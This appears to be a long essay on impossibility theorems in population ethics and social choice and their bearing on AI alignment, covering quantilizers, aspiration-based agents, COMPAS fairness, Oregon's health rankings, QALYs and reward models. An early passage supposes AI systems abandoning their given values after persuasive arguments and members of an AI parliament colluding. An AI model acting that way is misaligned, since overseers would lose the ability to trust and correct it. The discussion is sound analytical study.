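In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose a system that requires such agreement. They are concerned with arguments that evolution shaped human values without tracking moral truth, rather than with the impossibility theorems. An AI system that encountered such an argument after its release might abandon the values its developers gave it. Dale and Saad consider it unrealistic to keep these arguments from a highly capable system, and dangerous to let it change its values whenever it finds one convincing. They think it is better for a system to change its values too little than too much, because a mistaken change could be catastrophic, while people can correct a failure to change.

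Dale and Saad would therefore give power to a parliament of AI systems that think in different ways, and let it act only when most or all members agree. An argument that misleads one member is less likely to mislead enough of the others. They suggest a test with three copies of the language model GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show the copies made-up evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing a person (who, unknown to them, doesn't exist) in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no. Three copies of one model may share more weaknesses than their assigned roles suggest, so passing would be weak evidence that the method works. Dale and Saad also warn that members who debate might collude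 or fall into groupthink.

If the parliament requires unanimity, every member has a veto, as in Gibbard's oligarchies. Its collective ranking then has gaps, and the parliament does nothing whenever its members disagree. Members who held the three rankings in the table would not agree on any pair, so the parliament would keep whichever world it started with, even if that was the world of dull lives. Dale and Saad accept that their approach loses much of its appeal where delay is dangerous, as in combat or motorway driving.

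## Does settling for good enough avoid the problem?

Most of the planners so far look for an option that no other option beats. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding rule. He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices can rank every possible result. He suggested that they instead set an aspiration level, count results that reach it as satisfactory, and search until they find an option sure to produce a satisfactory result. Someone selling a house might set the level at $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions. The next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ ways, but by looking for clearly winning positions he had to examine fewer than 100.

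Simon later called this satisficing, and saw it mainly as a way to save effort and cope with limited information. A seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, for example, but offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote turned satisficing into a moral view, on which an act can be right because its outcome is good enough, even if a better outcome was available.

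### What the rule permits

Satisficing leaves the ranking of outcomes as it was. If a planner accepts the total view, a large enough world of dull lives is still better than a world of excellent ones, but the planner may no longer have to create it. Whether that is so depends on what counts as good enough. In the table, three planners all rank worlds by total welfare:

| Option | Total welfare | Standard: at least 900 | Standard: at least 1,500 | Standard: at least half the best total |
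|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Ten people at 95 | 950 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2,000 people at 1 | 2,000 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ten people at −90, 2,000 people at 1 | 1,100 | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

With a standard of 900, the planner may choose the ten excellent lives, which a planner who maximises total welfare must reject. But the planner may also choose the last option, which adds ten terrible lives to the dull world for no reason. A maximiser would never do that. With a standard of 1,500, the planner has to choose the dull world, just as a maximiser does.

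The relative standard fails if the planner gets another option, such as creating 20,000 people at level 1. The best total is then 20,000, so only options with at least 10,000 are good enough, and the planner must choose the new one. The same happens with any fixed percentage of the best total, because a large enough population of dull lives always raises the standard above the total for the excellent lives.

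The planner could add a second rule, such as choosing the highest average welfare among the options that are good enough. With a standard of 900, this selects the ten excellent lives. But if the choice is between eight people at 100 and 900 people at 1, only the dull world reaches the standard, so the second rule can't change the result.

### Worse for no reason

The last row of the table illustrates the standard objection to satisficing. Suppose a hundred patients are about to receive a cure, and curing ninety would be good enough. The rule then permits someone to block treatment for ten patients, even if this benefits nobody. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that every version of the view permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

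Tim Mulgan objected that satisficing condones obviously wrong acts, including murder. Defenders usually reply to such objections that people may do less than the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice. *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* makes this a condition on what is good enough. Mulgan could change the case so that the better act would leave the agent paralysed. The paper's reply is that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a sacrifice does not automatically make the worse act permissible. That avoids the counterexample but leaves open when a worse act is permissible. Bradley considers versions of satisficing that appeal to sacrifice and thinks they fail too.

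Richard Yetter Chappell's version of satisficing limits how much willpower morality can demand. People must still do as much good as they can with the effort they actually make, so someone who could cure a hundred patients as easily as ninety must cure all hundred. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, argues that this version also fails.

Even if one of these replies works, it won't help with the Repugnant Conclusion. Each permits a worse outcome only because of what the agent would have to sacrifice for the better one. A government or an AI system that chooses between two future populations may not have to sacrifice anything. If it also accepts the total view, it must choose the dull world. Simon's reasons don't apply either when all the options are known and the planner has already added up their welfare.

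### Choosing at random from ordinary actions

Another reason to avoid maximising is that the score may be wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design for AI systems whose objectives leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

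A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. It might reflect how often human traders would choose each trading plan. The system then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by score, such as expected profit.
2. It keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution. If q is 0.1, these are the highest-scoring actions that together have a base probability of 10 per cent.
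3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Let p(a) be the base probability of action a. The actions that remain had a total probability of q, so the system divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. The others now have a probability of zero. No action is therefore more likely than p(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

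expected harm = sum of (new probability of a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of p(a) × h(a).

So with q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the system simply imitated the traders. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that traders would choose causes a crash, and these plans are also the most profitable:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance that the system picks a plan that causes a crash |
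|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the traders) | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 100% |

A maximiser would also be certain to cause a crash. The last row shows that the bound is useless when q is as small as the base probability of disaster. It is also useless when ten times the ordinary harm is intolerable. For example, if a crash costs $10 trillion, even the traders' expected harm is $1 billion per choice, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises it to $10 billion.

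A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution being fairly safe. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to base the distribution on human behaviour, because people who write an objective may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from in general, and how anyone would estimate the expected harm. It also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, perhaps until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer that builds another system also has no special reason to make it a quantilizer.

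Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If a system keeps the top tenth at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of steps 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to compute a policy, but it assumes that costs are independent, which would be false if steps that are harmless separately were disastrous together.

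A quantilizer that scores plans by total welfare would seldom create a vast dull world if ordinary planners almost never do. Suppose one in a thousand of their plans leads to such a world and those plans score highest. With q = 0.1, the system chooses one of those plans once in a hundred times. This is much better than a maximiser, which would always choose one, but it is still ten times as often as the ordinary planners. The protection comes entirely from how rarely ordinary planners choose such plans, since those plans still score highest.

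### Aiming for a range

Quantilizers still select for high scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that have no score to raise. The user chooses several quantities to measure and a set of acceptable values, called the aspiration set. For example, the instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each limits the number of apples, the number of oranges and the total cost. The agent must keep the expected totals within the set, and it never combines them into a single number.

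To do this, the agent adjusts its target as events unfold. Suppose it aims to pick 11 kilos of apples on average. In good weather its possible plans yield between 10 and 30 kilos, and in bad weather between 0 and 10. If both kinds of weather are equally likely, the expected yield can be from 5 to 20 kilos. A target of 11 lies 40 per cent of the way along that range, so the agent goes 40 per cent of the way along whichever range it then faces. It aims for 18 kilos in good weather and 4 in bad, which average 11. With two quantities, the agent works with positions inside a triangle whose corners are three reference plans. Dima and colleagues prove that their method always meets the aspiration if the aspiration is initially feasible and the agent has a correct model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. Many plans usually qualify, so the agent can use additional safety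 criteria to choose a cautious one.

An aspiration set can exclude the Repugnant Conclusion directly. A user could ask for between five and twenty people with a total welfare of at least 80 per person. That rules out 2,000 people at level 1, despite their high total. But the limits apply to expected totals, not to each possible result. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of ten people at level 100 and a 10 per cent chance of ten people at −100 qualifies, because its expected total is 800. The agent would need a further criterion to avoid such a plan.

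Programmers often set targets of this kind unprompted. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts a study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs that computer science students wrote to search for goods or play Monopoly. The students had unlimited computing power and their grades depended on performance, yet none of the programs used the exact optimal strategy. In the search task, a few students told their programs to stop at a price below about 800, though the optimal cutoff was 789.20. Judges found that about three quarters of the programs followed the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation, in which people deal with the most urgent goal first, stop when results are satisfactory, and lower targets they can't reach. So people naturally write objectives as targets, at least in tasks where narrowly missing the optimum does little harm.

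### From better to permissible

An aspiration set separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones without ranking them. Many moral rules similarly divide acts into permissible and wrong. Since most of the theorems concern what is better, they might seem not to apply to such rules.

Arrhenius shows in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* that they don't. He restates the conditions in terms of wrong choices and adds Separate Satisfiability, the principle that in every situation at least one available act is not wrong. His proof works for the four worlds in Eckersley's cycle, if a planner has to choose one of them:

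| World | Population | Why choosing it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 billion people at 2 | World 4 has the same number of people, and all are better off. |
| 2 | 1 million at 101, 999 million at 1 | Even world 3 is wrong, and world 2 has less welfare and more inequality. |
| 1 | 1 million at 100 | Even world 2 is wrong, and it makes the first million better off and adds only good lives. |
| 4 | 1 billion at 3 | Even world 1 is wrong, and its lives are excellent, while those in world 4 are barely worth living. |

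All four choices are wrong, which contradicts Separate Satisfiability. The proof uses neither a ranking of outcomes nor transitivity.

Someone could accept that whatever the planner does is wrong, but Arrhenius thinks it should at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. A moral theory could also give no verdict on such menus, but then it couldn't forbid a clearly wrong choice if one were added, such as a fifth option in which everyone has a very bad life.

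A more promising reply is that whether a choice is wrong depends on the alternatives, as under Voorhoeve's rule for headaches and injuries. In Parfit's mere addition paradox, a planner may choose A+ when the only alternative is A, B when the only alternative is A+, and A when the alternatives include B. These judgments are consistent, because nothing like transitivity holds for permissible choices. *Acts and Outcomes* (Parfit 1996) gives an example. If you can save a stranger's arm only by making a great sacrifice, you may either save it or do nothing. If the same sacrifice could save both arms, it would be wrong to save only one, but you may still do nothing.

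Arrhenius words most of his conditions to allow for this. Under these conditions, if two choices are both available and the first is wrong, so is the second, but the first need not always be permissible or the second always wrong. In his example, two friends need equal help with their gardens. If you have promised the day to your aunt, it is wrong to help either friend, but the promise gives no reason to treat them differently.

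Still, dependence on the menu gives a reason to reject the step from world 2 to world 1. Perhaps a planner who creates the extra 999 million people must treat them fairly, which makes world 2 wrong when an equal world is available. A planner who chooses world 1 never creates them, and so treats none of them unfairly. This is like doing nothing for the stranger. Arrhenius accepts that the condition behind this step is questionable and replaces it with versions of Weak Non-Sadism and General Non-Extreme Priority that forbid certain acts. It is hard to think of a further option that would make those acts permissible. Combined with a version of the condition against repugnance, a weak principle about equality, and Egalitarian Dominance, these replacements again leave no permissible choice in some situations.

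Parfit raises a different problem for menu-dependent rules. If the dull world really is better, their defenders still have to explain why choosing it is wrong. Breaking a promise can be wrong even if it improves the outcome, but there is no similar objection to having more than two children. Parfit also rejects the explanation that nobody is worse off for never being born, because it would excuse policies that make life much worse in later centuries but also change who is born. Arrhenius answers that the facts about people's lives can be reasons in themselves. A planner may choose world 1 over world 4 because everyone in world 1 has an excellent life, without first ranking the two worlds.

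A satisficer who ranks the four worlds by total welfare avoids the contradiction. But if 100 million units of welfare are enough, all four worlds are permissible, so the planner may choose world 3 even though a billion people would each be better off in world 4 and no one would be worse off. If the standard is 2,500 million, the planner must choose world 4 and may not choose the world of excellent lives. Someone might defend the lower standard by saying that choosing world 4 over world 3 goes beyond duty. Arrhenius replies that heroic acts, such as running into a burning house to save its residents, go beyond duty because they involve a sacrifice, and the planner makes none.

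## What happens when an explicit formula is put to use?

The planners discussed so far have been imaginary, but courts and health services already use explicit formulas to make decisions about real people. Some of these formulas have produced verdicts that angered the public. A better formula would have helped in some of these cases, but in others every possible formula would have broken some attractive principle.

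### A dispute about risk scores

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk, and a new arrest as reoffending.

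| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS is biased against black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a flag means much the same for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the program in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

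Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no program could have satisfied both sides. Four quantities describe how a test performs in a group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but are flagged anyway.
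- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the test fails to flag.

For any test whatever,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula comes from counting people. Suppose two groups of 2,000 have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and a test has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In each group, the test flags 70 per cent of reoffenders and raises one false alarm for every four correct flags.

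| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Others flagged | 175 | 70 |
| All who do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. If the base rates differ, the only way to equalise all three measures is to raise no false alarms or to flag no reoffenders.

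Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores that express probabilities. They wanted such a score to be calibrated in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and so on. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise everyone else. Call these averages x and y. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of reoffenders, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

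p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x).

If x and y are the same for both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge who estimates the risks without a computer.

Hiding race from the program doesn't help. COMPAS doesn't ask about race, but other answers can carry the same information. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that if base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes all information about the outcome.

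### Which kind of fairness matters?

A developer can still choose which principle to break. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same PPV for both groups, lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to that of white defendants would make it miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders. She thinks letting the PPVs differ may be better, at least in some cases. If both groups had the error rates that ProPublica found for all defendants together, about 67 per cent of flagged black defendants would reoffend, but only about 56 per cent of flagged white defendants. White defendants could then complain that the program flags them on weaker evidence.

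The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a program can be perfectly fair even if its error rates and positive predictive values (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) both differ between groups. In his example, everyone has a biased coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have a chance of 0.75 and 8 have a chance of 0.125. In room B, 10 people have a chance of 0.6 and 10 have a chance of 0.4. If the coins land as expected, each room has ten heads and ten tails. The program wrongly predicts heads for three of the tails in room A and four in room B. It misses one of the heads in room A and four in room B. When it predicts heads, it is right 75 per cent of the time in room A but only 60 per cent of the time in room B. Nobody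 has treated the people in room B unfairly, since their coins are just harder to predict. Of eleven proposed fairness criteria, calibration is the only one that the program can't violate in this example.

If Hedden is right, a score can break the other conditions without being unfair, and the theorem doesn't force a repugnant verdict. The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove that a program is unfair. But people's coins in the example don't depend on which room they are in, whereas past discrimination may have affected the answers that raise a defendant's score. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the other conditions aren't necessary for fairness in every system, but they may be necessary in some of the most widely used systems today.

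The consequences of a flag also matter. If each flag added a year in prison, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about eleven weeks more on average than their white counterparts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends different criteria for different uses. Equal false positive rates matter most when a flag means detention, and equal false negative rates may matter most when it only leads to a second look. Calibration is essential when a doctor has to interpret the score. This is sensible, but a court that uses one score for both detention and supervision would still have to compromise.

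The size of the conflict depends on how accurate the score is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that a weighted sum of the violations of all three conditions equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much the groups differ. For the black and white defendants in Broward County, that measure is about 0.12, because black defendants made up 66 per cent of those who reoffended and 55 per cent of those who didn't. Halving the error would halve the total. When Elzayn and Goldin tried existing methods for making COMPAS predictions fairer, reducing one violation tended to increase another, and the total usually rose because accuracy fell. (Violations in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each violation is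 small.)

Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models can come close to meeting all the criteria if small differences between groups are acceptable, which makes the theorem less alarming in practice. But the gap between 67 and 56 per cent is not small, and it determines how strong the evidence must be before someone loses their liberty.

Some problems with COMPAS have nothing to do with the theorem. Barenstein (2019) found a processing error in ProPublica's data that had raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent, though it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If police catch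 offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ more than people's behaviour does. Better data could correct this, but the conflict would disappear only if the true base rates were equal.

### Oregon's list

Around 1990, Oregon decided to offer health insurance to more poor people by covering fewer treatments. The state told an eleven-member commission to rank treatments by their "comparative benefits" to "the entire population to be served" (quoted in Kitzhaber, *The Oregon Health Plan*). The legislature would then fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

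The commission's first draft, in 1990, ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. It divided the cost of each treatment by its benefit, calculated as the improvement in the patient's quality of life multiplied by the number of years the improvement would last. The draft caused the outcry by ranking tooth capping above surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill.

Made-up figures show how this can happen. Suppose capping a tooth costs $40 and improves someone's quality of life by a tenth for four years, while removing an appendix costs $5,000 and gives the patient 40 more years of full health. The cap costs $100 per healthy year gained, and the operation costs $125. For the price of one operation, the state could cap 125 teeth and gain the equivalent of 50 healthy years instead of 40.

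Better estimates of costs and benefits might have fixed some of the odd rankings, but not the general problem, which is that the formula lets enough small benefits outweigh a life. The commission gave up the formula. It sorted treatments into broad categories and ranked the categories, with life-saving treatments that lead to full recovery near the top. It then moved individual treatments by hand when their position seemed wrong. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 items, with bacterial pneumonia first and the treatment of babies born without brains last. The new list was still a complete ranking of its treatments, so completeness alone had not caused the first draft's verdicts.

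In August 1992, the federal government refused to let Oregon use the new list. According to *Medicaid* (1992), a set of papers from the US Department of Health and Human Services, the main reason was that the plan would discriminate against disabled people and so violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon then removed its survey ratings of quality of life from the method and won approval in 1993.

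### The value of a year of life

Oregon's first formula used a version of the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0, with most other states in between. Researchers usually get the numbers by asking people to rate descriptions of health states, but there can be many states to rate. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), five features such as pain and physical function, with three levels each, produce 243 states. The ratings may also be wrong, since people without a disability may overestimate how bad it is to live with.

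Even with perfect ratings, QALYs can put disabled people at a disadvantage. Suppose two people each need an operation to live another 20 years. Ann would live in full health, and Bob would have a disability that reduces the value of each year to 0.7. Saving Ann gains 20 QALYs and saving Bob gains 14, so if only one operation is possible, the formula favours Ann. Counting each of Bob's years as 1 would remove the difference, but curing his disability would then gain no QALYs.

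Changing the numbers doesn't help, because three plausible claims conflict. First, saving Bob is as good as saving Ann. Second, saving Bob and curing his disability is better than only saving him. Third, saving and curing Bob is as good as saving Ann, since either way one person lives 20 years in full health. The first and third claims imply that saving Bob is as good as saving and curing him, which contradicts the second.

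I think the best solution is to treat the first claim as a rule about choices, not outcomes. A hospital can give Ann and Bob an equal chance of rescue because they have an equal right to it, even if saving one of them would produce more welfare. It could still use QALYs to choose between two treatments for the same patient. A program that simply maximises QALYs can't include that rule.

With QALYs, small benefits to many people can also outweigh a large benefit to one, just as enough headaches outweighed torture. Giving 2,001 people an extra 0.01 of a QALY each counts as slightly better than giving one person 20 healthy years. Strict priority for saving lives would prevent this, but it would also require a health service to pay for a few more weeks of life for one patient before relieving severe pain in thousands of others. Most people would reject both extremes, and any formula between them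 has to set how many small benefits outweigh a large one.

### Do population theorems matter in practice?

None of these cases involves a trillion dull lives, so someone might accept that formulas can conflict with fairness and still dismiss the theorems of population ethics as puzzles about worlds that nobody will have to rank.

Eckersley thinks that small decisions already involve the same conflicts, and he calls this reply "small-scale evasion". He also warns that human oversight is an imperfect remedy, because people can make a series of decisions that each look reasonable but together have bad consequences.

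He is clearly right about trade-offs between people who already exist, as Oregon's tooth caps show. Ordinary decisions can also involve the value of creating people, though this is less obvious. Fertility treatment is one example. Suppose it costs $40,000 for each baby born, and each baby can expect 80 healthy years. If the formula counts the baby's life, the treatment costs only $500 per QALY and will outrank much life-saving care. If it counts only the parents' benefit, it treats the existence of a happy child as neutral. A health service that ranks fertility treatment by QALYs therefore has to accept or reject the intuition of neutrality, at least implicitly.

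However, choosing between theories doesn't always change what one should do. Arrhenius and colleagues argue that rival theories may recommend the same climate policy. Their example is a programme that improves the education and status of young women in poor countries. The women live better lives and choose to have fewer children, which the total view counts as a loss. But if having fewer children slows climate change enough to allow more good lives in later centuries than the programme prevents in this one, both total and average welfare rise. The total and average views then both recommend the programme, and so does maximin if the worst-off people also gain.

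Arrhenius and colleagues use a stylised graph of the benefits of cutting emissions to argue about what could be true, and did not measure how often the theories agree. They point out that agreement on the best policy may not be enough when politicians have to compromise. Eliminating emissions entirely might be best on both views, while a 90 per cent cut is nearly as good on one and much worse on the other. A government that must give up something on climate to get a health bill passed needs to know which view is right. Animals are another exception, because environmental change may alter how many exist much more than how well they live.

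The theories seem to disagree more clearly about preventing human extinction, since the total view gives enormous weight to future generations. Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that even here the theories' recommendations might overlap more than people expect, because economic growth, education and better technology improve lives now and could also reduce the risk of war or pandemics. If so, special measures such as deflecting asteroids might add little. That is possible, but the theories would still differ on a measure that reduces the risk of extinction without improving anyone's life in the meantime.

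Eckersley and Arrhenius et al. can both be right, because whether the theories agree depends on the available options. A climate policy that is best on every view avoids the conflict, but a court that must score two groups with different base rates has no such option unless it can predict perfectly.

Arrhenius and colleagues also consider applying the principles only to populations that could really exist. They prove that a complete ranking can satisfy limited versions of the conditions in Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. One such ranking follows the total view up to some population size, such as 10⁸⁰ people, and caps the value of larger numbers. It ranks every population, unlike Cowen's proposal, which compares only populations below a maximum size.

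But this ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only because that conclusion covers excellent populations of every size. Suppose the limit is 10⁵⁸ people and an excellent life is a hundred times as good as a dull one. As Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge, the total view still ranks some dull population within the limit above any excellent population of up to 10⁵⁶ people. A much lower limit doesn't help either, since 2,000 people at level 1 outrank ten people at level 100.

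## What do the results mean for reward models?

Oregon's officials could see the formula that ranked tooth caps above appendicitis surgery, so they could reject it. AI developers seldom write such a formula. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the choices. The model may give a bad answer the higher score because people disagreed in a way that no single ranking can accommodate, because the model is too simple to fit what they agree on, or because their choices are a poor guide to what they value. Impossibility theorems explain only the first cause, and each cause needs a different remedy.

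### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model predicts people's choices from the difference between two answers' scores, where r(y) is the score of answer y. Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. For each choice of an answer y₁ over another answer y₂, it adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))),

which is small if y₁ scores much higher and large if it scores lower. The scores with the smallest total penalty win, and they rank every pair of answers even if the votes form a cycle.

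When annotators disagree, this fitting works like an election. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that if there are unlimited votes and each answer can have any score, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score under this voting rule is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn answer.

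At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can reduce the total penalty. Differentiating the penalty shows that the model's average predicted win rate for y must then equal y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Every answer faces the same rivals (counting each answer as tying with itself), so the predicted win rate depends only on r(y) and rises with it. The answer with the higher Borda score must therefore also have the higher r.

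Suppose five annotators rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model mispredicts the win rate for every pair but correctly predicts each option's average win rate. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with the other two, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

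This verdict is easy to defend, since two of the five annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers and note the standard complaint that it rewards bland ones. But without C, A would win by three votes to two, so the rule violates Arrow's condition of Independence. Arrow's theorem makes some violation of his conditions unavoidable, and this one is far from repugnant. Many developers also simplify the votes before training by recording only which answer won each comparison. This step can change the winner, even though it looks like data cleaning. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first.

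Adding versions of an answer can also change which answer ranks first. Suppose the AI system generates three more answers that are nearly identical to A, and annotators split evenly between any two versions. A now wins 54 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 52 per cent, so A takes the lead although no annotator has changed their mind. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody must still decide which answers count as similar.

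Training can turn small differences in score into large differences in probability. Developers train the AI system to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is larger if the penalty is weaker, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the three-answer example, B scores about 0.31 higher than A, so training multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 1.4 if β is 1 and by about 21 if β is 10.

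### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score, so a model that can give each answer any score will rank the pair correctly. Real reward models must also score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features that many answers share. This restricts the scores they can give, and in 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the restriction can reverse a unanimous preference. Their result covers reward models that add up weighted features, and holds for the Bradley–Terry penalty and many others.

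*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simple example with a single annotator. In a version with specific numbers, each answer has two features, which we can call detail and honesty. The annotator values an answer at half its detail plus all of its honesty. The reward model's weights on these features can be any two numbers whose squares add up to 1.

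| Answer | Detail | Honesty | Value to the annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator ranks the answers P, Q, R, but the model ranks them P, R, Q. P differs from the other two mainly in being much more detailed. Fitting P's comparisons with Q and R well improves the model's overall fit more than ranking the close pair Q and R correctly, so the model puts almost all its weight on detail. It then scores Q below R because Q is slightly less detailed, and gives almost no weight to Q's greater honesty.

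The limit on the weights is less artificial than it may look, because the Bradley–Terry penalty creates a similar limit when several annotators disagree. A large score difference incurs a large penalty whenever some people prefer the lower-scoring answer.

A more flexible reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for polynomial scores of any fixed degree, some sets of answers and annotators produce a fitted model that does so. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, if the weights have a suitable limit. Better data can help. Reward models that add up weighted features respect unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and the two answers in each pair are always the same distance apart. Even then, they can contradict a consistent set of majority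 preferences.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the comparisons as given and change the scores. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying the feature by a weight can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so the middle answer can never come first. With a weight of 1, adding a correction of 1.001 to the middle answer puts it first, with scores of 0, 2.001 and 2. Nasipuri and colleagues show how to compute the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference, and every majority preference too if those contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, their method drops enough majority preferences to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones.

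The corrections cover only answers that people have already compared, so they can't help with new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also propose a way to choose the feature weights so that the scores contain fewer mistakes without the corrections. On a real set of human preferences, these scores contradicted unanimous or majority preferences 16 per cent less often than Bradley–Terry scores based on the same features.

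These failures differ from the paradoxes of population ethics because a ranking that respects the unanimous preference always exists, even though the fitted model doesn't produce it. The proofs also use answers and annotators chosen to produce the failures, and many developers train the features along with the weights, so the results give little indication of how often the problem occurs in practice.

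### What the votes leave out

A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose one answer is worth 0.1 more to each of 60 people, and another is worth 0.9 more to each of 40 others. The second answer produces more welfare, by 36 to 6. But if people always choose the answer they value more, the votes would be the same if all 100 people cared equally, so collecting more votes doesn't show how strongly people care.

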